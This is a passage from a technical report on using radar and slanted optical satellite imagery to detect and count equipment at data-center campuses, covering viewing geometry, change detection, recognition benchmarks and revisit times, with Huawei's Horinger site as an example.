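A box 3 m high disappears completely in the shadow behind the hall if it stands within about 12 m of the wall, as chillers and generators often do. If the satellite looks straight at one of the hall's long sides, the row of equipment on the near side lies under the layover and the row on the far side lies in shadow. In a second image from the opposite direction, the first row lies in shadow and the second lies under the layover.

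A steeper view can bring the far row out of the shadow. At 20° the shadow is only 7 m long, although the ground resolution is coarser and the layover on the near side almost doubles. The satellite could also look along the hall, which leaves the yards on both long sides clear. But these satellites mostly fly close to north–south, so they look roughly east or west, and a hall whose long sides face those directions is the worst case. ICEYE can turn the view by up to 45° forward or back, but this increases the layover, according to Doerry and Bickel.

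The "sweet spot" for radar images from aircraft has been put at incidence angles of about 45° to 80°. ICEYE specifies its satellites' standard performance for 20° to 40°. Satellite images therefore show more layover than many of the aircraft images used to advertise radar.

### Which equipment radar can detect, count and identify

The radar version of the NIIRS scale lists tasks that are closer to this equipment than its military origins suggest. ICEYE rates its Spot images at 5.5 on this scale, Spot Fine at 6.3 and Dwell Precise at 7.2. The tasks come from the radar list in the *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* and from a newer official list that Doerry and Bickel reproduce:

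| Radar rating | Task | Closest data-center equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Detect smokestacks in industrial facilities | Gas-turbine stacks |
| 4 | Detect recent cable scars between facilities | Cable trenches |
| 4 | Detect individual vehicles in a row at a known motor pool | Generators in a known yard |
| 5 | Tell a large mast antenna from a large power-transmission tower | Lines into a substation |
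| 5 | Detect the break between railcars, and so count them | Rows of generators or chillers |
| 6 | Detect cargo on a railroad flatcar | Equipment on a bare pad |
| 7 | Detect the break between the cab and trailer of a truck | Narrow gaps between units |

The radar and visible-light scales are not interchangeable. Telling railcars apart requires a rating of 5 in a radar image but only 3.7 in a visible-light image. In *Image Interpretability Rating*, a presentation to a working group on SAR, Sequeira (2022) also argues that a radar scale has to cover more than resolution, including factors such as layover, shadow and speckle. Even an image rated 6.3 would not show chillers that lie in the hall's radar shadow.

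With that condition, the ratings and the geometry suggest the following conclusions for images with a resolution of 25 to 50 cm. All are inferences, because none comes from a test at a data center.

| Equipment | Likely appearance | Detect | Count | Identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor substation | Dense cluster of very bright points and lines | Yes | Towers, probably; transformers, unreliable | Probably, from its layout and power lines |
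| Generator row | Bright edges at regular intervals | Yes | Probably, if gaps are about 1 m or more | No |
| Chiller row | Bright edges at regular intervals | Yes | Units as for generators; fans doubtful | No |
| Rooftop units | Bright marks, displaced toward the satellite | Usually | If well spaced | No |
| Tall stacks | Bright lines pointing toward the satellite | Yes | Probably | As stacks |
| Open trench | Thin bright and dark line | Depends on its direction | Not applicable | No |
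| Refilled trench | Little or no change in brightness | By comparing phase | Not applicable | No |

Radar shows substations better than it shows the other equipment. Their steel frames have many right angles that return strong echoes, and an analyst can follow the transmission towers that lead to them. But the same echoes make the transformers hard to count. At an incidence angle of 35°, the echoes from a frame 15 m high overlap about 21 m of ground in the image, which may include the transformers beside it. An indoor substation looks like any other building on radar.

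A row of generators resembles a string of railcars, so counting the generators should be possible in a Spot Fine image and perhaps in a Spot image. It may be harder than counting railcars, though, because generators often stand next to a hall, while railcars usually stand in the open. The direction of the row also matters. If the units are 2.4 m wide and 3 m high, with 1.2 m gaps, the gaps stay open when the satellite looks across the row. When it looks along the row, each unit casts a shadow about 2 m long, which fills the gap behind it, and the unit's echoes overlap those from about 4 m of ground in front. The top edges are still 3.6 m apart and may form a regular series of bright marks, but each mark can mix echoes from two neighboring units, so the analyst has to decide whether one mark represents one unit.

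A radar image does not reliably show whether such a row consists of chillers or generators, because both are metal boxes of similar size beside the same wall. In a photograph at 30 cm, the fans are usually enough to tell them apart.

Rooftop units are the only equipment that radar might pick out better than a photograph does. Even white boxes on a white roof should stand out, because a smooth roof looks dark to radar and the boxes' corners look bright. Gravel, pipes and the low wall around the roof's edge would reduce this advantage. The analyst also has to correct for the building's height before placing the units on a plan.

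A stack 10 m high appears as a line about 14 m long that points toward the satellite, with a 7 m shadow on the other side. Parallel lines of equal length would be good evidence of a row of gas turbines. A trench 1 m wide spans about two to four resolution cells. When it runs across the satellite's line of sight, its far wall faces the radar and returns a bright echo, and part of its floor is in shadow. Neither the echo nor the shadow appears when the trench runs along the line of sight.

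The closest published image is of a larger industrial site, Intel's Ohio One chip-factory project. EOS Data Analytics, which resells radar images, shows the site in a partly cloudy photograph and in a SAR image that the clouds do not affect. The two images show that radar can capture large structures through cloud. The company says the radar maps "exact structural geometry" but gives no measure of error, and layover alone can shift a roof in the image by more than the width of an equipment yard.

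### Coherent change detection

An ordinary radar picture shows only the strength of each echo. The satellite also records each echo's phase, and comparing the phase in two images of the same place can reveal changes too small to see in either image. SERTIT, a remote-sensing center in Strasbourg, cites this sensitivity as a reason not to treat radar as a mere substitute for photographs.

The method works because speckle is repeatable. If a patch of gravel is undisturbed and the satellite returns to the same position, the stones produce the same pattern of echoes. Moving a stone about 8 mm toward or away from the satellite changes the length of the round trip by half a wavelength, which reverses its echo. Digging a trench through the gravel and refilling it moves every stone in the trench, so the phases in the two images no longer match there, even though the surface may look the same.

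The computer measures the match, called coherence, over a small window of pixels:

coherence = |Σ(A × B*)| ÷ √(Σ|A|² × Σ|B|²)

A and B are the values of the same pixel in the two images, each a complex number that holds strength and phase. The asterisk reverses the sign of the phase. If the phase difference is the same throughout the window, the products add up and the coherence is close to 1. If the soil has changed, the differences are random and the products mostly cancel. The coherence then averages just under 0.2 in a window of 5 × 5 independent pixels, because 25 random values rarely cancel exactly.

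Features narrower than the window are harder to locate. With 50 cm pixels, a 5 × 5 pixel window is 2.5 m wide, so undisturbed ground on both sides dilutes the signal from a 1 m wide trench. Soil piles and digger tracks widen the disturbed strip, which may make it easier to find than the trench alone.

Both images have to come from nearly the same viewpoint. For flat ground viewed at a 35° incidence angle with a bandwidth of 600 MHz, a difference of about 2.5° in incidence angle destroys all the coherence, even if nothing has moved, and a difference of 1° removes about 40% of it. The direction of view along the flight path has to match too. An analyst usually needs to plan the pair in advance, because two archive images rarely meet these conditions, and to order the complex files, because the ordinary picture files leave out the phase.

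Satellites that repeat their ground track make changes easier to detect. The software company CATALYST lists a repeat period of about seven days for Umbra's satellites. ICEYE says its fifth-generation satellites will repeatedly pass over the same place from the same angle, making even small changes stand out, but it gives no rates of missed changes or false alarms.

False alarms are likely at a data center because rain, snow and growing plants also reduce coherence. On a busy construction site, vehicles disturb most of the ground between any two passes, so a new trench is hard to distinguish from the other changes. The method is more useful at a finished campus, where a fresh strip of disturbed ground from the substation to a hall could be the first sign of an expansion.

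Smooth pavement is another difficulty, because it returns so little energy that the radar's own noise can dominate. ICEYE's specification for Spot Fine allows about 5 to 25 times as much noise as the level Doerry and Bickel describe as common for radar at these frequencies. They suggest that comparing phase may require noise of only about a tenth of that common level. A dark road can therefore look changed even when it hasn't, so an analyst should check how strong the original echoes were before reporting work there.

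Published uses of repeated radar images mostly concern larger changes. Xu, Barbot and Wang combined free SAR images with nighttime light data to study damage to infrastructure across Ukraine. EPRI's *Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) from Satellite Imagery* proposes comparing images from before and after a storm to find fallen trees and structures near power lines. Destroyed buildings and fallen trees are much easier to detect than one refilled trench, so neither publication gives an error rate that would apply to a campus.

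### Tests of recognition software

Among recent experiments on recognizing objects in radar images, *SARLO-80* (2026) uses the images closest in sharpness to the commercial ones. It pairs radar images at 80 cm resolution with photographs, and reports that some objects that are easy to describe in the photographs are much harder to recognize in the radar images. It also warns against standard scores for written captions, which depend more on the form of the sentence than on its match to the picture. Under these scores, a caption paired with the wrong image did almost as well as the right one.

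*XLSAR-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 405 complete radar scenes that average about 7,150 pixels on each side. The 17,915 tasks include counting objects in a whole scene, in a chosen area, and under several conditions at once. The models had persistent trouble with small targets, partly because shrinking a scene to fit the model loses detail, as it does with large photographs. Cropping keeps the detail but removes the surroundings.

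Models trained on photographs can misread radar images. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) warns that a model with no radar training may mistake speckle for ordinary image noise, mistake a radar shadow for one cast by the sun, or describe strong echoes in terms of color. An automated count from a general-purpose model therefore deserves little trust unless the model's developers have tested it on radar.

Combining radar and optical images can improve detection. *M4-SAR* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents 112,174 pairs of free radar and optical images, with nearly a million labeled objects in six classes, including oil tanks, wind turbines and bridges. Using both images raised the detection score by 5.7% over using one. But the images have a resolution of 10 or 60 m, and the objects are mostly far larger than a chiller. *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities* (2025)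 comes closer to industrial equipment, with oil tanks in high-resolution radar images. Its 820 image pairs include photographs with artificial fog, which provide a controlled test of detection in bad weather. Oil tanks are large, round and usually well spaced, so detecting them would be weak evidence that the same method could detect a tight row of boxes beside a wall.

Wang and colleagues' labeling method also suggests a way to use radar at a campus. Objects have such unclear edges in radar images that non-experts struggle to mark them accurately, so the team marked them in cloud-free photographs and transferred the labels to the radar images. An analyst can likewise identify each row of equipment in a clear photograph of the site, then find its echoes in a radar image from about the same date. If a later radar image from the same angle shows ten more bright edges at the end of a row of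 known chillers, it is reasonable to guess that they are ten more chillers. The analyst would need another photograph to identify a new row in a new place.

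## How does a slanted view change what can be counted?

The pixel counts given so far for chillers, fans and other equipment apply to a camera pointed almost straight down. A slanted photograph is coarser, and it can show every unit on a roof but none of a row of chillers on the ground.

Satellites look sideways because they seldom pass directly over a given campus. WorldView-3 photographs a strip only 13 km wide, but by tilting up to 30° either way it can reach any target in a corridor about 725 km wide. Vantor accepts the loss of resolution in return for more chances to photograph a place, according to its *A unique perspective*. In an emergency, the first clear image may be very slanted. After Hurricane Maria, the first public, cloud-free, high-resolution image of San Juan, Puerto Rico, was taken at 51.9° off-nadir (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019, *SpaceNet MVOI*).

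### How pixels grow with the angle

The satellite, the target and the center of the Earth form a triangle. The law of sines then gives the incidence angle:

sin(incidence) = ((R + h) ÷ R) × sin(off-nadir)

R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km, and h is the satellite's altitude. At WorldView-3's altitude of 617 km, the factor (R + h)/R is 1.097. An off-nadir angle of 30° has a sine of 0.5, so the sine of the incidence angle is 0.548 and the incidence angle is about 33°.

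The same triangle gives the distance to the target:

distance = R × sin(incidence − off-nadir) ÷ sin(off-nadir)

At 30° off-nadir, the satellite is 724 km from its target. The patch of ground each pixel covers widens in proportion to that distance, from 31 cm when the satellite looks straight down to 36 cm. Because the view meets the ground at a slant, the patch also stretches along the line of sight by a factor of 1 ÷ cos(incidence angle), to 44 cm. At 45° off-nadir, the distance is 919 km, the incidence angle is 51°, and each pixel covers 46 by 73 cm.

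| Off-nadir angle | Incidence angle | Pixel on the ground | Pixels per 1.2 m fan, row across / along the line of sight | Ground hidden behind a 20 m hall | Roof hidden behind a 4 m screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 31 × 31 cm | 3.9 / 3.9 | None | None |
| 15° | 16° | 32 × 34 cm | 3.7 / 3.6 | 6 m | 1.2 m |
| 20° | 22° | 33 × 36 cm | 3.6 / 3.4 | 8 m | 1.6 m |
| 30° | 33° | 36 × 44 cm | 3.3 / 2.8 | 13 m | 2.6 m |
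| 45° | 51° | 46 × 73 cm | 2.6 / 1.6 | 25 m | 4.9 m |

These figures agree well with the operators' own. WorldView-3's 2017 data sheet gives an average pixel of 34 cm at 20°. Airbus' *Pléiades Neo User Guide* (2023) lists pixels of 35 by 42 cm at 30° and 45 by 71 cm at 45°, compared with 30 cm when the satellites look straight down.

Whether an analyst can count the fans in a row depends on the row's direction. At a 45° viewing angle, a row running along the line of sight falls below the two pixels per fan needed for counting, while a row at right angles to it stays above. Airbus adds that pixel spacing on the ground grows mainly when the satellite rolls to the side. When it pitches forward or back, the timing of the image lines keeps their spacing largely constant, although each detector still averages light over a stretched patch of ground.

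If the average pixel size is used in the rating equation, a WorldView-3 image loses about 0.4 of a NIIRS level at 30° and 0.9 at 45°. The light also passes through about 20% more air at 30° and 60% more at 45°, so haze weakens the contrast further.

### What an image sold as "30 cm" contains

Airbus resamples its map-projected Pléiades Neo images to 30 cm pixels at every viewing angle. At 45° off-nadir, each original measurement covers as much ground as 3.6 of these pixels. A chiller 2.4 m wide still appears eight pixels wide, but the satellite may have taken only three or four measurements across it.

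Maxar's *Tasking Parameters* classes WorldView-3 images as "30cm-class" up to 30° off-nadir, and WorldView Legion images up to 24°. By the calculation above, the average WorldView-3 pixel at 30° is about 40 cm. An image in the 30 cm class can therefore be close in sharpness to GeoEye-1's 41 cm images taken from directly overhead.

The resolution quoted for a very slanted image can make it seem sharper than it is. Vantor gives a resolution of about 70 cm for an image of Washington, D.C., that WorldView-3 took from near Bermuda, 1,400 km away and about 62° off-nadir. That figure accounts only for the greater distance (31 cm × 1,400 ÷ 617). On flat ground, each pixel would have been about 2 m long in the viewing direction.

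An analyst can avoid the problem by reading the angles in the file's metadata, the technical record delivered with the image. *LoDEOT* (2026), a study of building outlines in slanted images, cites a pointing range of 45° to either side for China's Jilin-1 GF03D and notes that nobody can infer a common viewing direction from the satellite's name.

### What a hall or a screen hides

In a slanted photograph, the top of a building leans away from the satellite and covers the ground behind it. Radar layover goes the other way, toward the satellite. The depth of the hidden strip is:

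hidden strip = height × tan(incidence)

A hall 20 m high hides about 6 m of ground at 15° off-nadir and 13 m at 30°. Calculating this requires the incidence angle, which is larger than the off-nadir angle because the Earth is curved. The diagram in *Off-nadir angle*, a guide from the image reseller Geopera, ignores this curvature and gives a displacement of 0.47 times the height at 25° off-nadir. Including it gives 0.52, or 10.5 m instead of 9.4 m for a 20 m hall.

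The hall hides a narrower strip at the top of the equipment than at ground level, so the height to use is the difference between the hall and the equipment. Suppose chillers 3 m high and 2.4 m wide stand lengthwise along the far wall, 3 m away from it. The hall rises 17 m above their fans, so at that level it hides everything within 17 m × tan(incidence) of the wall. At 15° off-nadir, this distance is 5 m, and less than half a meter of each chiller's width is visible. From about 16° off-nadir, the hall hides the whole row.

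Chillers that stand end-on to the wall are easier to count. If each is 12 m long and starts 3 m from the wall, the outer 4 m is still visible at 30°. The analyst can count the units by their ends but can't count all the fans.

These worst cases assume the satellite is looking straight across the hall. At 60° from that direction, the hidden strip is half as deep. If the satellite looks along the hall, the long sides stay clear, but the units in a row can block one another. A chiller 3 m high hides 2 m of ground at 30°, more than a typical 1.2 m gap. From about 20°, the analyst no longer sees any ground between the chillers, only the side of the next one. If that side is in shade, it still separates the two units, but a sunlit white side beside a white top can make them look like one.

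Rooftop screens cause a smaller problem. At 30° off-nadir, a 4 m screen hides 2.6 m of the roof behind it, but only about 1 m at the height of a 2.5 m unit's top. It therefore hides pipes and the bases of units more than it hides the fans on top. At 45°, it hides nearly 5 m of roof and could cover most of the top of a unit close behind it.

Slanted views also put rooftop equipment in the wrong place on a map. At 30°, everything on the roof of a 20 m hall appears 13 m from its true position unless the supplier has corrected the image with a model of the building. An analyst who lays a site plan over the image could assign a rooftop unit to the equipment yard next door.

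### Shadows in winter

The sun's rays follow the same geometry as the satellite's line of sight:

shadow length = height ÷ tan(sun's elevation)

WorldView-3 and Pléiades Neo both cross the equator at about 10:30 a.m. local solar time. At that hour on December 21, the sun is about 23° above the horizon at 40° north, close to the latitude of Huawei's Horinger campus. A 20 m hall then casts a 47 m shadow, compared with 9 m in late June. The winter shadow points slightly west of north, so it covers the tops of any 3 m chillers within about 37 m of the north wall.

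Equipment in shadow is still partly visible because light from the sky reaches it. Brightening the image may be enough to count the chillers, but their fans are harder to count because shadow reduces their contrast more than it reduces the detector's noise. Maxar accepts orders with the sun as low as 15° above the horizon, when the same hall would cast a shadow 75 m long.

The viewing direction can make this worse. If the satellite looks north across a hall that runs east–west, the hall hides part of the north yard, and winter shadow covers the rest. If the satellite looks south, the north yard is visible but in shadow, and the hall hides part of the sunlit south yard. One winter image may therefore show only one of the two yards well.

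Low sun also makes some equipment easier to count. Shadows darken the gaps between chillers of equal height without falling on their tops, so the units are easier to tell apart. In the same December light, a 10 m exhaust stack casts a 23 m shadow.

### What slanted views add

A slanted image shows walls, doors and the sides of equipment. In Vantor's example of a nuclear site, details on the front of a reactor building are visible at 26° off-nadir but not at 5°. At a data center, a similar angle could show wall vents, unfinished cladding or equipment under an open-sided canopy.

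A slanted view makes stacks easier to count because it shows their height. At 30° off-nadir, a 10 m stack extends 6.6 m across the image, or about 15 pixels, so an analyst is less likely to mistake it for a box.

A slanted view shows the side of a chiller, where the compressors distinguish it from a dry cooler. But the side of a 3 m tall unit is only 4.5 pixels tall at 30° and about five at 40°, and beyond that the growing distance to the satellite cancels any further gain. Five pixels might show a dark band of machinery under the fans, but probably not enough detail to identify it.

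The lean also reveals a building's height. If a roof corner appears shifted 13 m from the ground below it, dividing by tan(33°) gives a height of 20 m. A one-pixel error changes the result by about 0.7 m. Shadow length gives an independent check if the ground is flat. Software can also estimate heights from a single slanted image. Wetstone's *Overhead Geopose Challenge* describes one such model, built for a public contest.

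### Combining views

Two images, one taken from the east and one from the west, can together show the yards on both sides of a hall, including ground that either image alone would miss. This works only if other halls don't block the view and nobody moves equipment between the two dates.

Airbus also sells "tri-stereo" sets, in which the satellite photographs a site looking forward, down and back during one pass. Airbus says the middle image reduces the risk of missing hidden items. These satellites fly close to north–south, so the forward and backward views mostly reveal equipment hidden north and south of a building. If the pass lies well to the east of the campus, the satellite looks west in all three images, and a tall hall can hide the same western yard in each. Seeing that yard then requires another pass to the west of the campus.

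*Analysis of critical parameters of satellite stereo image for 3D reconstruction* (2019) found that smaller angles between two images generally gave better 3D surface models once software had filled the gaps, because wide angles leave more of the scene visible in only one image. Larger differences in the sun's position also increased the error, so two opposite views from the same season are better than one from June and one from December.

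*From Orbit to Ground* (2025) uses a generative method to reconstruct city buildings from very slanted satellite images. Its 3D models retain windows and vertical edges better than those from an earlier method. The models could help an analyst understand a campus's layout, but the method generates plausible textures that may not be accurate, so an analyst should count fans or vents only in the original photographs.

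Images taken from opposite sides are harder to compare over time. The roof of a 20 m hall appears to move by 16 m between a view at 20° from the east and one at 20° from the west. *S2Looking* (2021), a dataset for detecting changes to buildings, identifies this shifting of tall objects as a challenge for detection software. An analyst should compare images taken at similar angles and from similar directions, then use a different view to check yards hidden in those images.

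### Experiments on accuracy and viewing angle

SpaceNet, a series of public datasets and contests, produced the standard early test of how a slanted view affects accuracy. On December 22, 2009, the WorldView-2 satellite photographed the same 665 square kilometers around Atlanta 27 times in five minutes, at angles from 7.8° to 54°. Weir and colleagues published the images in 2019 with outlines of 126,747 buildings. The weather, sun and buildings barely changed during those five minutes, so differences in accuracy came mainly from the view.

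They trained several models to outline the buildings and scored them from 0 to 1. The best model's score fell by almost two-thirds:

| Off-nadir angle | Original images | All images reduced to 1.67 m pixels | Model trained only on views up to 25° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 25° to 40° | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 40° and above | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The scores hardly changed when the team reduced every image to the resolution of the most slanted one, so coarser pixels were not the main cause of the lower scores on slanted images. A model trained only on near-overhead views almost completely failed on images taken more than 40° from vertical, so a program that counts well from overhead may be useless on a slanted image.

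The result does not transfer directly to chillers. Most of the buildings were around 25 pixels across, large enough to remain visible at a resolution too coarse to show a row of fans. The scoring also required each outline to overlap the building's true position on the ground. At 45°, the roof of a house 6 m high shifts by almost 8 m. If the house is 12 m wide, a program could trace the roof perfectly and still score nothing for it. An analyst who only needs to count roofs would lose less accuracy than these scores suggest.

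The direction of view mattered as well as the angle. Models trained on north-facing images did especially badly on south-facing ones, and Weir and colleagues tentatively attribute this to lighting and shadows. The images were taken one day after the winter solstice, which probably made the effect stronger than it would be in summer. Topcoder's *The Challenge Defined*, a summary of the contest based on these images, also reports problems with the south-facing ones.

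Shadows may reduce accuracy even when the camera looks nearly straight down. In a later SpaceNet contest on tracking building changes, IQT, whose laboratory helped run the series, found that accuracy fell markedly at higher latitudes. IQT suspects that longer shadows and larger seasonal changes were the cause, but did not test this.

Newer experiments score roof outlines and ground outlines separately. In *DragOSM*, Li, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested several programs on images from 41 cities. One of them, OBM, scored 89 out of 100 for outlining roofs in both steep and slanted views. Its score for outlines on the ground dropped from 87 in steep views to 79 in slanted ones, because walls covered part of the ground. This fits the geometry of data centers, where rooftop units generally stay in view and equipment beside the wall does not.

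The team's own program starts from an existing map and moves each outline to fit the image. It scored 91 for ground outlines in slanted views and 93 in steep ones. An analyst can likewise use an earlier overhead image of a campus as a map of where each row should be. This works for known buildings and equipment but can't reveal a new row that the hall completely hides.

A good overlap score can hide errors that matter for equipment. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *ObliCity* that reducing the error in a roof's displacement by 3 to 5 pixels barely changes these scores. In 50 cm imagery, 3 to 5 pixels is 1.5 to 2.5 m, about the width of a chiller. When annotators matched roofs to the ground by hand, the team redid only the cases where two people disagreed by more than 10 pixels. People also find it hard to locate the base of a building when its walls or neighboring buildings cover it.

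In *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), object detectors also did consistently better on drone images taken with the camera pointing straight down than on those taken with it pointing 30° below horizontal. *Improving Building Segmentation for Off-Nadir Satellite Imagery* (2021), which used the Atlanta images, found that its model's predictions of building edges became less certain as the view became more slanted. None of these experiments counted cooling equipment, so there are no measurements of how viewing angle affects the accuracy of chiller or fan counts.

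### Angle limits for counting

Providers set their angle limits for general image quality. Airbus states its limits as incidence angles and Maxar uses off-nadir angles, so a 30° limit from Airbus is slightly stricter than a 30° limit from Maxar. The Airbus ordering options come from its *One Tasking Technical Specifications* (2021), which was written for its older satellites. The UP42 advice comes from its *Viewing angles*.

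| Source | Limit or advice | Approximate off-nadir angle |
|---|---|---|
| Maxar, default order | 30° off-nadir, adjustable from 5° to 45° | 30° |
| Airbus, planned orders | 20° or 30° incidence, or a custom limit | 18° or 27° |
| Airbus, urgent orders | Up to 52° incidence unless the customer chooses less | 45° |
| UP42, most uses | 20° incidence | 18° |
| Geopera, rule of thumb | Quality worsens faster above about 20°; most automated analysis is unreliable above 45° | 20° and 45° |

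Maxar's default order also accepts a GSD of 50 cm, so an analyst who wants to count fans has to request 30 cm explicitly.

For fans and rooftop units, a limit of about 20° off-nadir is reasonable. Up to that angle, pixels are at most 36 cm long, and some ground still shows between chillers spaced 1.2 m apart. Analysts can count large cooling-tower fans at 30° or more if nothing blocks the view. Tighter limits leave fewer chances to take the picture, so there is little reason to require 20° for equipment that is easy to see at 30°.

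For equipment on the ground, the direction of view matters more than the angle. A satellite looking from the far side of a 20 m high hall would have to be within about 9° of overhead to show the full tops of chillers 3 m behind it. If the satellite looks from the chillers' side, the hall can't hide them at any angle. Maxar lets customers specify a range of compass directions as well as a maximum angle. An analyst studying a hall with yards on both sides can therefore order two images at up to 20° or 30°, one from each side, and count each yard in the image taken from its side.

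## How often can a given campus be photographed?

A satellite's orbit limits how often it can photograph a campus, but analysts usually get far fewer images than the orbit allows. A single satellite like WorldView-3 can view a campus at 40° north from within 20° of vertical about 80 times a year. For Huawei's Horinger campus, which is near that latitude, Epoch AI's public page shows seven high-resolution images taken over almost three years.

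### How an orbit sets the revisit time

WorldView-3 circles the Earth every 97 minutes, or almost 15 times a day, and passes close to both poles. The Earth turns beneath it, so each daylight pass crosses the equator about 2,700 km west of the one before. The 725 km corridor that the satellite can reach by tilting up to 30° covers 27% of the distance between passes. A campus on the equator therefore comes within reach about once every 3.7 days:

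average revisit time in days = distance between tracks ÷ corridor width

The tracks converge toward the poles. At 40° north they are about 2,070 km apart, and at 60° about 1,350 km, so the same satellite returns more often. The angle limit works in the other direction, because a smaller off-nadir angle means a narrower corridor:

corridor width = 2 × Earth's radius × (incidence angle − off-nadir angle)

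Both angles are in radians. For a single satellite at WorldView-3's altitude, the two formulas give these averages:

| Largest off-nadir angle allowed | Corridor width | Revisit at the equator | Revisit at 40° latitude | Revisit at 60° latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 332 km | 8.1 days | 6.2 days | 4.1 days |
| 20° | 452 km | 6.0 days | 4.6 days | 3.0 days |
| 30° | 725 km | 3.7 days | 2.8 days | 1.9 days |
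| 45° | 1,302 km | 2.1 days | 1.6 days | 1.0 day |

For a campus at 40° north, if an analyst tightens the limit on viewing angle from 30° to 20° to count fans, the average wait grows from 2.8 to 4.6 days and the number of chances a year falls from 128 to 80. If the analyst also needs a view from the east, to see a yard that the hall would otherwise hide, only half the corridor is usable and the wait doubles to about nine days.

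WorldView-3's 2017 data sheet gives a revisit time of 4.5 days at 40° north for views within 20° of vertical, close to the calculated figure. It also gives a revisit time of less than one day for images with a GSD of 1 m, which means views more than 50° from vertical. Only the 4.5-day figure is relevant to counting equipment.

These are averages. Chances to photograph a campus often come in clusters, with two on neighboring days and then a gap of a week, because the satellites' tracks shift a little each day before the pattern repeats.

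If an operator spaces its satellites evenly, doubling their number halves the wait between images. Most imaging satellites cross a given place at about the same local time each day, typically in mid-morning, when the light is good. To get images throughout the day, an operator needs satellites in other orbits. Some of Vantor's WorldView Legion satellites stay at middle latitudes, where they pass more often and at varying hours, but they provide few images of the far north.

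A satellite's agility, or how quickly it can turn from one target to the next, limits how many targets it can photograph on a pass. A campus directly under WorldView-3's track stays within 30° of vertical for about 105 seconds. If turning to each target and photographing it takes 15 seconds, the satellite can photograph about seven places in that time. A campus in a region with many other targets may therefore not be photographed even when the satellite passes directly overhead.

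Planet's 3 m-resolution PlanetScope satellites and Sentinel-2 avoid this competition because they photograph everything beneath them in strips. Sentinel-2's strip is 290 km wide, so one satellite covers the equator in ten days and two cover it in five. A PlanetScope strip is only about 32 km wide, so covering the equator every day takes at least 80 satellites.

### Current constellations

Vantor's ten satellites can return to high-priority places 15 times a day, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. At 40° north, ten satellites in WorldView-3's orbit would average only 2.2 chances a day to photograph a site from within 20° of vertical, 3.5 within 30° and 6.3 within 45°. The rest of the advertised 15 presumably come from the mid-latitude orbits, very slanted views, or both. Three of the ten satellites are in the 50 cm resolution class.

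The Vantor and Planet figures in the table come from Scientific American. The note on Sentinel-2A comes from ESA's service notice *Copernicus Sentinel-3A Unavailability for Lunar Observation planned on 31/05/2026* (2026).

| Class | Constellation | Satellites | Revisit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 50 cm | Vantor | 10, of which 7 are in the 30 cm class | Up to 15 times a day | High-priority places; no angle limit given |
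| 30 cm | Airbus Pléiades Neo | 2 | A day or less | By calculation, views up to about 45°; about 2.3 days at 40° north with a 20° limit |
| 50 cm | Airbus Pléiades | 2 | Daily | Very slanted views |
| 3 m | Planet | About 200, including its sharper satellites | Daily for much of the Earth | No order needed; near-vertical views |
| 10 m | Sentinel-2 | 2, plus Sentinel-2A until December 31, 2026 | 5 days with two satellites | Free; strips overlap away from the equator, so often sooner |
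| SAR, 25 cm to 1 m | Umbra, ICEYE, Capella | Figure is for one satellite | About 2.2 days, by calculation | 40° north, altitude of 550 km, incidence angle of 20° to 40°, day and night |
| SAR, coarse | Sentinel-1 | 2 in the standard constellation | 6 days for an identical view | Free; too coarse to count equipment |

Radar works at night, so a radar satellite can image a campus on both its northbound and southbound passes. This advantage disappears when comparing the phase of two images, because they must be taken from matching viewpoints.

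Planet's revisit time at 50 cm depends on how many Pelican satellites it has in orbit, and the company is still adding more. Vantor, Airbus and Planet have also announced sharper satellites, which are still in the planning stage.

Sharper satellites may also return less often. Flying lower can give a finer GSD, but the same 30° tilt then reaches less ground. At an altitude of 300 km, the corridor is about 350 km wide and the average revisit time at 40° north is 5.5 days, twice WorldView-3's. An operator would need twice as many satellites to have the same number of chances to photograph a campus.

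Igor Morić, a Princeton researcher quoted by Scientific American, calculates that all commercial imaging satellites together could photograph every spot on Earth every few hours. To get that coverage, an analyst would need accounts with many companies and enough money to pay for images from all of them. Many of the images would also be too coarse to show a chiller.

### From a chance to an image

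On each pass, the operator's software chooses which orders for new images to fill, and customers who pay for a higher priority go first. If the software selects an order on one pass in three, the average wait for a view within 20° rises from 4.6 days to about two weeks, not counting delays from cloud.

Some customers reserve satellite capacity. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) describes an agreement giving German civil authorities exclusive tasking of high-resolution satellites. Planet calls Germany the first civil government to buy this service. Such a contract can pay for satellites that Planet would not otherwise have launched, but other customers cannot use them to photograph a data center while they are reserved for Germany.

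Delivery time is rarely the limiting factor. Vantor can deliver an image in as little as 15 minutes, but that speed matters mainly for military use and hardly at all for counting chillers. An ordinary buyer who goes through a reseller can expect to wait longer. A delay of a few days doesn't harm a construction timeline as long as the analyst dates each image by when the satellite took it, not when the file arrived.

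Price is a tighter limit. At $15 per square kilometer, the lowest rate the Federation of American Scientists gives, an image of a 2-square-kilometer campus would cost $30. A recent sharp image costs far more, partly because suppliers usually set a minimum area, which tends to be larger for new images than for archive ones. Even at the $15 rate, an image of the same campus would cost $375 with a 25-square-kilometer minimum and $1,500 with a 100-square-kilometer minimum.

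Archive images are cheaper but exist only where an earlier customer or the satellite operator itself wanted a picture. Campuses near cities, ports and military bases are therefore more likely to have them. Archive coverage of data centers may also be growing, since investors and utilities now pay to monitor them. Vantor's *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026) advertises recurring images of such sites, with examples from Mexico, France, Virginia and Abu Dhabi. Some of those images may later be for sale to other customers.

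### Seven images of Horinger

Builders began clearing the Horinger site on October 8, 2023. Epoch AI displays seven high-resolution images of it through August 20, 2026, an average of one every 150 days. In that time, WorldView-3 alone would have had about 230 chances to photograph the campus from within 20° of vertical.

Cloud must have ruled out many of those chances, but it probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The archives may hold images that Epoch AI did not buy or does not show, so the figure of seven shows what a well-informed private research group works with and is only weak evidence of how often satellites photographed the site.

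The gaps between observations leave a wide window for each building's starting date:

| Building | Capacity added | Last earlier observation | First seen operating | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 MW | February 24, 2025 | June 11, 2025 | 107 days |
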